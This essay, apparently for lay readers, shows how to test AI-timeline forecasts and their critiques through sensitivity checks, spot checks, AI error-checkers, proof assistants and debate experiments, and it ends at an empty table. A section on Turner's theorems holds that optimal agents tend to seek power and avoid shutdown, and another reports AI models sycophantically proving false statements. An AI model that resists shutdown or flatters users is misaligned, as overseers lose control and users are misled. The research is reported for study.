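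Mowshowitz is right that nobody proposed to start at 15 nanoseconds, so the test does not refute the forecast from 15 minutes. But it does show that the curve cannot be a general law of AI progress. It also shows that two guesses, the 4.5 months and the 10%, set the latest possible arrival date in this case, and that no measurement of what AI can do today will make that date later. Mowshowitz's point about human involvement explains why AI would not speed up research earlier, but the forecasters model that effect separately. The 45 months come from their other assumption, that longer tasks get progressively easier to master, and his defence does not explain why that would start at 15 minutes.

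Extreme inputs mislead when the modeller claimed only that the model was approximately right over a limited range. It helps to try an input that someone might defend before drawing a conclusion from an absurd result. On this curve, starting at 5 minutes instead of 15 moves the date for Jurkovic's threshold by about two months, which is a small change.

### Rival curves

Another test is whether a different curve would fit the same data equally well. If it would, the data are not a reason to prefer the modeller's curve.

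Titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. The first has the shape used in AI 2027, without the research speed-up. It starts at a time horizon of 9.5 minutes, its first doubling takes 0.3855 years, and each later doubling takes 8.38% less time than the one before. These doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 0.3855 / 0.0838, so the curve reaches infinity after 4.6 years. The second, which he calls "quadexp", also accelerates but never becomes infinite. The two are almost indistinguishable on the existing data, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and quadexp gives one of a few months.

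A reader who can't fit curves can still compare the number of parameters in a model with the number of data points. There were 11 data points. By titotal's count, a simplified version of the time horizon method with the research speed-up has six parameters, the full version has nine, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method adds about five more. With that many parameters to adjust, a modeller can match 11 points in many ways.

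The count exaggerates the problem, though. Mowshowitz replies that many of these parameters are far from free and that the forecasters did not choose them to fit the past. A parameter whose value comes from an independent source doesn't make the curve more flexible, so only parameters without such a source belong in the count. He also says that the superexponential curves describe something that has yet to happen, so nobody should expect them to match old data. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad fit, but it also means that old data can't be evidence for the curves.

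Titotal then drew six curves and gave a rationale for each, based on which data points to trust. The dates below are when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues and each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups, using Jurkovic's middle values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
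| The faster pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off after a last burst | never | never |

Titotal says that he endorses none of the six forecasts and does not think them equally likely. The five that reach the thresholds by 2035 are not independent evidence that AI will arrive soon, because they mostly share the assumptions that current trends will continue and that time horizons measure the right thing.

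Mowshowitz replies that everyone already knew this and that forecasters use much more than METR's data, though he adds that AI 2027 probably understates the uncertainty. So he and titotal agree that the data don't determine the shape of the curve, but disagree about whether the other reasons are good enough to choose one. A lay reader can ask for those reasons. Lifland said he preferred his curve to quadexp because of intuition, which justifies leaning towards his curve but not ignoring the later dates.

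### Changing one number at a time

Sensitivity is how much the headline result moves when one assumption changes. A reader can test it by listing the numbers that go into the model, choosing a plausible low and high value for each, and recalculating with everything else held fixed. Some forecasters publish a web page with sliders for this. Otherwise, a simplified formula is often enough.

The formula for shrinking doublings is simple enough to use here. It gives 37 months for Lifland's threshold, before accounting for any research speed-up, and the table starts from that figure.

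| Number changed | Values tried | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 45 minutes, 5 minutes | 35, 38 |
| Threshold | 1.5 months, 10 years of work | 29, 37 |
| Shortening per doubling | 15%, 5% | 28, 51 |
| First doubling time | 2.5 months, 9 months | 21, 74 |

The first doubling time matters most, even more than the 10% shortening. Its range is the forecasters' own 80% interval, while the ranges for the starting horizon and the shortening are only illustrative. The choice of range affects the ranking, because an input seems more important when it is allowed to vary more.

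Mowshowitz writes that modellers have to justify their choices "if and only if those decisions matter to the outcome". A reader should therefore look for a number that strongly affects the result but has little justification.

### Bio Anchors

On at least one account, the best-known forecast to go wrong in this way is Bio Anchors (short for "biological anchors"). In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive (Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). Cotra announced her work that September in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well". Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the original result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, explains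 "transformative" in his lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, as powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

The model has three inputs, set out in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023): the amount of computation it would take to train such an AI, the rate at which new ideas reduce that amount (algorithmic progress), and the growth of the largest training runs as hardware improves and companies spend more. In the model, the AI arrives when the largest training run reaches the required amount of computation.

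The biological anchors are guesses about how much computation the AI will need. One assumes it will need about as much as a human brain. Another uses the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors. Davidson's 2023 model built on hers and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

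In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that the model went wrong on algorithmic progress rather than on the anchors, which look like its shakiest part and drew most of the early argument. Cotra and Davidson, he says, expected effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while a later estimate from the research group Epoch put it at 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's figure was 200%, a tripling.

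To see what this does to a date, suppose AI has to cross a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The time needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

- At 3.6-fold a year, 12 ÷ 0.556 is about 22 years.
- At 10.7-fold a year, 12 ÷ 1.029 is about 12 years.

You can get the same answers without logarithms by multiplying on a calculator until you pass a trillion. Raising only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, gives growth of about 8.3-fold and a wait of 13 years, so this one number accounts for nearly all of the difference. The real models are more complicated. For example, growth in computing power slows sharply after about 2029 in Davidson's original settings.

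Any reader could have seen that this number was weak, because Cotra said so. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she wrote that of the model's four main components she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found from six data points that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

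A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one, while nobody could yet aim directly at transformative AI. She added that many readers would want to change her assumption. Using the paper's rate instead of hers cuts the wait in the trillion-fold illustration from 22 years to 18. Even the paper's rate was much too slow for the largest AI systems. Alexander explains that later research found far faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was by then an easy task.

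### What the critics of Bio Anchors objected to

Alexander compares this diagnosis with what critics had said earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, since either existing methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones. Alexander thinks the new paradigm has not appeared but that the argument for an earlier date was basically right. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky had said that much of Yudkowsky's critique compared the report with past failed forecasts of the same type, and that he did not think this weakened the report much.

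The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model added little to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. Almost as an aside, he quoted Cotra's admission about algorithmic progress and noted that the forecast for it came from one paper on image classifiers. Alexander thought the main complaint was mistaken but the aside identified a real weakness, which nostalgebraist had found by reading what Cotra said about her own evidence.

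About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it treated important quantities as single fixed values instead of ranges. Cotra had told readers which parameters mattered most and given them a tool for changing the numbers, but people can have the right tool and still not try a large enough value. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers current.

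Alexander's verdict is contested, and he is not a neutral judge of whether AI is coming soon, because he wrote the final text of AI 2027. He apparently relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), but its growth figures differ from his. It gives about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original model and 12-fold for Epoch's data. At those rates, closing the trillion-fold gap would take 30 years and 11 years respectively.

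Crox reran Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Faster growth alone moved that date to late 2034, and cutting the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³² alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's headline figure, averaged over several scenarios, was 2030. Crox attributes only about half of the change to the growth figures. The other half comes from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and Crox calls this the more debatable of the two updates.

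So the amount of computation needed, which the anchors were meant to estimate, may have mattered about as much as algorithmic progress. Alexander disagrees, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The arithmetic is consistent with either view. At 3.6-fold annual growth, each order of magnitude in the requirement shifts the forecast by 1.8 years, so an error of one order hardly matters, but an error of nearly four shifts it by six or seven years.

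Other critics dispute Alexander's claim that there was no new paradigm. Since 2024, developers have gained a lot by letting AI systems compute for longer before they answer, and these critics think this is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander considers it too small to count.

Measured growth has exceeded the rate Cotra assumed, but we can only compare her date with current forecasts, because the event itself has not happened. Her median of about 2050 looks too late only if those forecasts are roughly right, and some of them come from models that also have weak inputs.

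Even a careful sensitivity test can't reveal a factor the modeller left out, or whether the modeller had a respectable-sounding answer in mind from the start. If so, a higher figure for algorithmic progress might only have led the modeller to choose a more cautious figure somewhere else.

### Spot checks

Checking a citation takes no mathematics. A reader can open the source, find the number, and see whether it measures what the argument needs. For example, Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but in Crox's post the growth figures bring the model's date only to 2034.

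Critics make the same kinds of mistake as forecasters. One critic of Bio Anchors reported that making computers six times cheaper raised the model's chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 34% to 52%, which would be a ridiculous jump. In nostalgebraist's post, where the percentages came from, the 34% assumed no improvement in computers and the 52% assumed an 864-fold improvement (144 × 6). The critic had misread the factor of 864 as a factor of 6, and corrected the error when a reader pointed it out. The actual increase is about six percentage points per tenfold improvement, which is unremarkable for a model that spreads its probability over some twenty orders of magnitude.

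Titotal also made an arithmetic error when he wrote that, on the forecasters' assumption, going from one-month to two-month tasks is "60% easier" than going from one-day to two-day tasks. There are between four and five doublings from a day to a month, and 0.9 multiplied by itself that many times is roughly 0.6, so the later step is about 60% as hard, or 40% easier. Correcting this doesn't undermine his argument. Errors of this size usually don't change the conclusion, so a reader who finds one should check what depends on it before counting it against the author.

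If the claims you check are all correct, what you can conclude about the rest depends on how you chose them. Suppose you pick ten citations at random and all hold up. If a quarter of the document's citations were bad, that would happen only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the power of 10), so an error rate that high is unlikely. If one in twenty were bad, it would happen about 60% of the time, so you have learned little about rarer errors. A random sample can also miss the one number that decides the result, so it makes sense to check the inputs that most affect the result first, then sample the rest.

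Karnofsky describes a much deeper check, which he calls a "minimal-trust investigation". You take a narrow question and trace it to the original evidence without relying on anyone's word. Doing this for a few claims gives you some idea of how far to trust the author on the others. The inference has to be cautious, because the claims a lay reader can fully trace are the easier ones, and an author who copies figures accurately may still choose a bad equation. Some claims also have no underlying evidence to find. In the AI 2027 model, a reader could trace the 15-minute starting horizon to METR's measurements, but the sizes of the six gaps rest only on the forecasters' judgement.

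## Having the mathematics checked by others or by a machine

Some of the claims that decide a dispute, such as titotal's objection about the research speed-up in the AI 2027 model, cannot be checked with a calculator. For these, a lay reader can look for an existing check or get a new one from an AI system, a specialist or a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every step of a formal proof. The table lists the options roughly in order of how much time or money they require.

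| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Others have rerun the published code | Results that don't match the write-up, and strange results for other inputs | Mistakes in the code itself, because a rerun repeats them |
| Others have rebuilt the model from its description | Coding mistakes and steps missing from the write-up | Errors in data or assumptions that both versions share |
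| Peer review | Gaps in the argument and unsupported claims | Errors in code and long derivations, which reviewers seldom redo |
| An AI system | Many errors of algebra, arithmetic and consistency | A share of errors that varies greatly with the system and the instructions |
| A hired or consulted specialist | Errors within the specialist's own skill | Errors outside it |
| A proof assistant | Any invalid step in a proof | Definitions and premises that don't fit the world |

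### Reruns, replications and peer review

Rerunning a program shows whether it produces the published numbers, and it lets other people change the inputs. It is a weak test of whether the program is correct. The error in AI 2027's speed-up formula was in public code for about eight months, and titotal's reruns revealed a symptom of it but not the cause.

METR's time horizons, which the AI 2027 forecasters used as a starting point, had a similar problem. METR gives an AI system about 230 tasks, records how often it succeeds, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

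success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a skilled human, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the success rate is 1/2), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 but only 45 minutes when β is 0.5.

The fitting procedure should have chosen the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the code also contained a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, but this one made every curve a little too shallow. A strong AI system passes most of the tasks, so the data mostly determine the upper part of its curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.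 METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March 2026. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier systems changed less. The 80% horizons had generally been too low.

METR does not say who found the mistake or how. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, but rerunning that code would have reproduced the mistake. Someone who rebuilt the model from the plain equation would have got different numbers.

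The correction has only a small effect on forecasts. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the cut delays any given threshold by a little over a month. METR also tested other choices in its analysis, and several had larger effects. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent systems by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over 7. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Its published ranges, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction, already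 allow for that and are much wider than the correction.

An independent replication goes further than a rerun because someone writes a new program or analysis. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is an outsider's reanalysis of METR's public data. A statistician who does some work with METR commented that they had recently built a similar model and handled the 80% horizon the same way. Two people who reach the same method separately are better evidence for it than one. But both started from METR's tasks, so neither analysis would reveal a bad set of tasks. Someone has to look at the data to find that problem. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading systems of 2025 were, and you can verify that number by counting the tasks.

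In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few specialists to judge a paper before accepting it. The economist Tyler Cowen has urged people who argue for AI risk to submit their arguments to it. Peer review filters out some bad work but misses a lot. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that searched for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading peer-reviewed machine learning venues. Human experts examined 316 of its reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2% of them, or about 263. A confirmed mistake may not affect a paper's conclusion, but these results show that acceptance by a good venue doesn't guarantee that anybody checked a particular equation.

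### How well AI systems find errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and counted how many each AI checker found. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types (mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as contradictions). Each AI system was given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The researchers also tested their own checker, Skepthical, which combines several AI models with software for algebra, calculation and looking up cited papers. The table gives the percentage of errors found.

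| Checker | Astrophysics: all errors | Astrophysics: mathematics | Machine learning: all errors | Machine learning: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61 | 74 | 64 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61 | 76 | 81 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53 | 55 | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
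| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37 | 45 | 51 | 62 |
| Skepthical | 71 | 74 | 77 | 78 |

The same request can therefore produce a useful check or almost none, depending on which of three leading systems receives it. Two small models that other developers had trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors. A concise version of the instructions brought GPT-5.5 to 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, which was statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical, so you don't need all 978 lines.

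Access to tools helped only when the system used them. Claude Code, a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in this test, could run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper, replied without running anything, and found 29% of the errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 Python scripts and found 61%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. It found 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, against 47% for Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers. In machine learning, looking up cited papers made no significant difference, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

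False alarms about mathematics are common. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the leading systems on the original papers, without planted errors. Of the mathematical errors the systems reported, 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged clearly false in adjudication, compared with 3% for general problems. These shares depend on how many real errors there are to find, so they don't tell you how often a system will flag a correct passage.

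The detection rates may overstate how well checkers find natural errors. AI models planted the errors and decided whether a checker had found them, with a human check on only one paper. Errors planted by models can be easy to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors into papers, then discarded the ones that a model could find easily. Only 39% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, and only 7% of those by GPT-5. However, developers have released newer models since these tests, so current systems may do better.

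AI models also tend to agree with conclusions their users have already stated, which researchers call sycophancy. In mathematics, this can produce a persuasive proof of something false. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested for this by taking theorems from advanced competitions, using an AI model to turn each into a plausible but false version, and having an expert verify the results. It then asked models to prove the false versions. It gave the lowest grade to answers that tried to do so and the highest to those that disproved the false statement and recovered the original theorem. A reader who asks an AI system to confirm that titotal refuted the AI 2027 model may likewise get a persuasive argument for that conclusion even if it is false.

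### A procedure for using an AI checker

The following steps reduce these problems and don't require you to understand the mathematics. They are for checking a specific claim. Asking an AI system to summarise a dispute has its own risks.

1. Choose one claim that would change the headline result, and copy out the relevant passage with its definitions, data and code. Remove the names, and don't reveal which side you favour.
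2. In separate conversations, ask for the strongest error in the forecaster's passage and the strongest error in the critic's. Use the same wording both times and allow the same number of answers. As *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) observes, a checker that may list more problems is likelier to hit a real one.
3. Tell the system to run the code, show the inputs and outputs, and open any source that the claim relies on. Then look to see whether it did.
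4. Measure the checker by mixing passages with planted errors among clean ones, and record how it does on each.
5. Take any error it reports to the author or a specialist, along with the calculation.

You can plant errors without being a specialist. In the formula 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) from the AI 2027 discussion, for example, you could change the minus to a plus. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) has examples that need even less mathematics. In one, a speed-up of 2.25 times was changed to 2.5 times in one place while the results still gave 2.25. In another, a statement that a system had been trained and tested on separate data was changed to say that the data were the same. It's harder to be sure that a passage is free of errors, but passages from a standard textbook are a reasonable choice, as are derivations that both sides of the dispute accept. It helps if the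 test passages are about as difficult as the claim you care about, since a checker that catches a wrong percentage may still miss a wrong derivation.

Suppose the checker finds 7 of 10 planted errors and raises false alarms on 2 of 10 clean passages. You think there is a 40% chance that the disputed passage contains an error, which is odds of 2 to 3. The checker reports no error. It would report none about 3 times in 10 if there were an error and 8 times in 10 if there were not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The new odds are 2/3 × 0.375 = 0.25, or 1 to 4, so your estimate of the chance of an error falls to 20%.

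| What the checker reports | Chance if there is an error | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | A 40% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 20% |
| An error | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 70% |

When an untested checker reports no errors, that might be almost no evidence that the mathematics is correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the one-sentence request, found 2% of mathematical errors in astrophysics. If a checker with that detection rate never raises a false alarm and reports no errors, a 40% chance that the mathematics contains an error falls only to about 39.5%.

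Your 20% suspicion is a rough estimate because ten planted errors are a small sample. A checker that found 7 of 10 could plausibly have a true detection rate from 35% to 93%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 20%, those detection rates would put your suspicion between about 35% and 6%. The calculation also covers only one passage. A checker with this false-alarm rate will raise about six false alarms on a flawless document of 30 passages, so an alarm somewhere in a long document is unsurprising.

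If a second checker with the same rates also found nothing, the suspicion would fall from 20% to about 9%, but only if the two checkers were independent. A second system adds little if it overlooks the same kinds of error as the first. Running the same system again is easy, but it is the least independent second check available.

### Specialists and proof assistants

When the result depends on a claim, it may be worth paying a specialist to check it, or asking one for an hour of their time. A narrow question gets a better answer than a request to assess the whole dispute. For the AI 2027 model, a reader could have asked a mathematical modeller what progress the speed-up formula implies for past years and whether this matches the authors' own estimates. The reader can also ask the specialist to list what they checked and what they took on trust, and to show the numbers for anything they recalculated.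 A specialist who says "the paper looks fine" may have read only the argument.

To check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, someone translates the definitions and the proof into a formal language. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules, which removes almost all doubt about the steps. The translation takes skill and can take longer than writing the original proof, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the prose version. Most of what matters in an AI forecast isn't a theorem. Lean could verify that the shrinking doubling times in AI 2027 add up to 45 months, but not that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

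When an argument about AI does rest on a theorem, the premises must be checked separately, because a proof assistant does not check them. Two cases show how to do this, one used to dismiss the prospect of human-level AI and the other to warn about it.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In the peer-reviewed paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that creating AI with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to carry it out. They concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

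Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can get perfect examples of how people behave in different situations, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She only has to find a program that does noticeably better than chance at choosing behaviour that a human might show. Real engineers have worse data and fewer methods, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the difficulty of her task as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

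The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a method that succeeds. We could then give it data from another problem, where the task is to tell whether a short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does much better than guessing. If her method finds a program that beats chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second. Her method would therefore solve a problem that computer scientists class as intractable, so the method cannot exist.

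In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to a change of data in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data from any source whose examples a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work for arbitrary data, but the theorem then shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues have not proved the theorem for human behaviour.

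He also gives a test that a lay reader can follow, which is to replace "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. None of the mathematics changes, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label ImageNet, but machines learned to do this years ago. Guerzhoy's other example is telling dark images from bright ones, which the same proof would also rule out learning, though it is easy at any size. This example avoids an objection that a defender might raise to the first, that intractability is about how the work grows as problems get larger, while ImageNet has a fixed size.

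The lower-bound argument fails for the same reason. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but they may also have made it harder by requiring her method to handle data unlike anything people produce. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely and account for some learning methods being especially well suited to some kinds of data. One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this argument, because working memory is limited and people who use pen and paper leave intermediate steps that a machine could learn from.

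Guerzhoy's rebuttal refutes the claim that the theorem has been proved. It doesn't show that machine learning will produce human-like AI, and he says explicitly that he has not proved the opposite of the theorem. A reader who became confident because of this theorem that such AI is impossible should return to what they believed before they heard of it.

### Turner's power-seeking theorems

People who worry about AI risk often argue that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave this idea its first formal theory. The paper studies Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds where an agent moves between states and a reward function sets the reward it receives in each. It proves that certain symmetries in such a world are enough to make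 optimal behaviour tend to seek power for most reward functions.

Turner explains the idea with a small game in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can take candy and stay there for good, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. If the agent cares mostly about the distant future, it wants to end up at the outcome with the highest value. The three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of the possible reward functions.

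Turner measures power as the average value an agent can obtain from a state if it acts optimally. The best of *n* random values between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent with one option averages 1/2 and an agent with three averages 3/4. If shutdown is one of 1,000 final outcomes, all equally likely to be best, then avoiding it is optimal for 999 out of 1,000 reward functions. The result doesn't always hold, even in these simplified worlds. Turner describes one where, under a particular distribution of rewards, the move that leaves the agent with less power has about a 91% chance of being optimal.

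The theorem is about agents that act optimally for a reward function drawn at random. To conclude that a trained AI system will probably resist being shut down, we must also assume that training produces something close to an optimal agent and that its goals resemble such a random draw. In May 2023, Turner added a note calling his explanation "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in training. Developers use reward to adjust a system while it learns, but the finished system doesn't necessarily pursue reward.

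Some of the other premises turned out to be replaceable. The version of the theorems that Turner explains assumed that the rewards of different states are independent, and a later version dropped that assumption. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that agents in the real world can't observe everything and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extended the analysis to a range of ways of making decisions, and Turner says in his 2023 note that this work treats reward functions more realistically. That answers part of his objection, but a reader would still need evidence that the systems companies train make decisions in one of these ways.

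Turner's note also doesn't refute the worry about power-seeking, since a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) analysed the same idea more abstractly. He concluded that it contains at least some truth but might be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

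An author can be confident in a proof while the reader remains unsure of the conclusion. Suppose you are 99% sure of the theorem, because it has survived review and nobody has found a gap, but only 30% sure that its premises describe trained AI systems. The probability that the theorem is correct and supports the conclusion is then about 30% (0.99 × 0.3). Having Lean verify the proof would raise the 99% to nearly 100%, but the combined probability would still be about 30%.

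## Judging from the exchange between critic and author

Most readers will never hire a specialist, but they can read what a critic and an author wrote to each other. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from such an exchange without being able to tell which arguments are sound. The novice can look for what Goldman called dialectical superiority, which one expert has over another if she appears to rebut his points and he has no comparable answers to hers.

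Goldman and Levy both warned that a coached or hired debater can look superior in this way without being right. So it matters how often lay people pick the right side after watching better-informed people argue, which researchers have measured.

### Experiments with lay judges

Many of these experiments come from AI safety researchers, who hope that debates between AI systems will help people supervise systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. For comparison, the judge hears from a single adviser in other sessions, whom the researchers have argue for the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half.

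In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and in 74% of sessions with a single adviser. The researchers did not test judges without help, but in nine out of ten debates the judge's starting confidence was within five percentage points of 50%.

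When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so debate no longer helped. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used and rarely responded to its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at defending a false answer, so judges did well against it without an opposing debater.

Michael and colleagues then went through the human debates in which the judge had chosen wrongly. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from that debater. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could respond. A reader who stops after the critique, or after the first reply, makes the same mistake as the judges who stopped too early.

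In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters. For each turn, another model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues warn that the results depend on verified quotes. Without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

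Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, using four AI models from early 2024 as judges and no people. Debate beat the single adviser throughout. But on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, including mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge did worse after a debate. The tasks without hidden text are closer to an argument about equations than the story questions are, though people may do better or worse than the AI judges.

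Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it believed, as most authors do. The judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Reading a critique probably has both effects on a lay reader.

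Two later studies had people judge factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of these judges held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate was clearly better than the adviser for judges with mainstream views, but for sceptics the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In 140 sessions, an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge switched in about half of them.

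In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each person saw one debate or heard from one adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Each of the experiment's five versions had roughly 100 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points. The people who saw debates happened to start below chance, which may make the improvement look larger than it was.

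Some of Carro and colleagues' judges then discussed the debate in small groups, but this did not help, as 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining people's separate answers by majority vote worked better, with groups going from 43.1% right before the debate to 62.5% after it. Friends reading the same dispute should write down their verdicts before they talk.

| Study | Task | Human judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
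|---|---|---|---|---|---|
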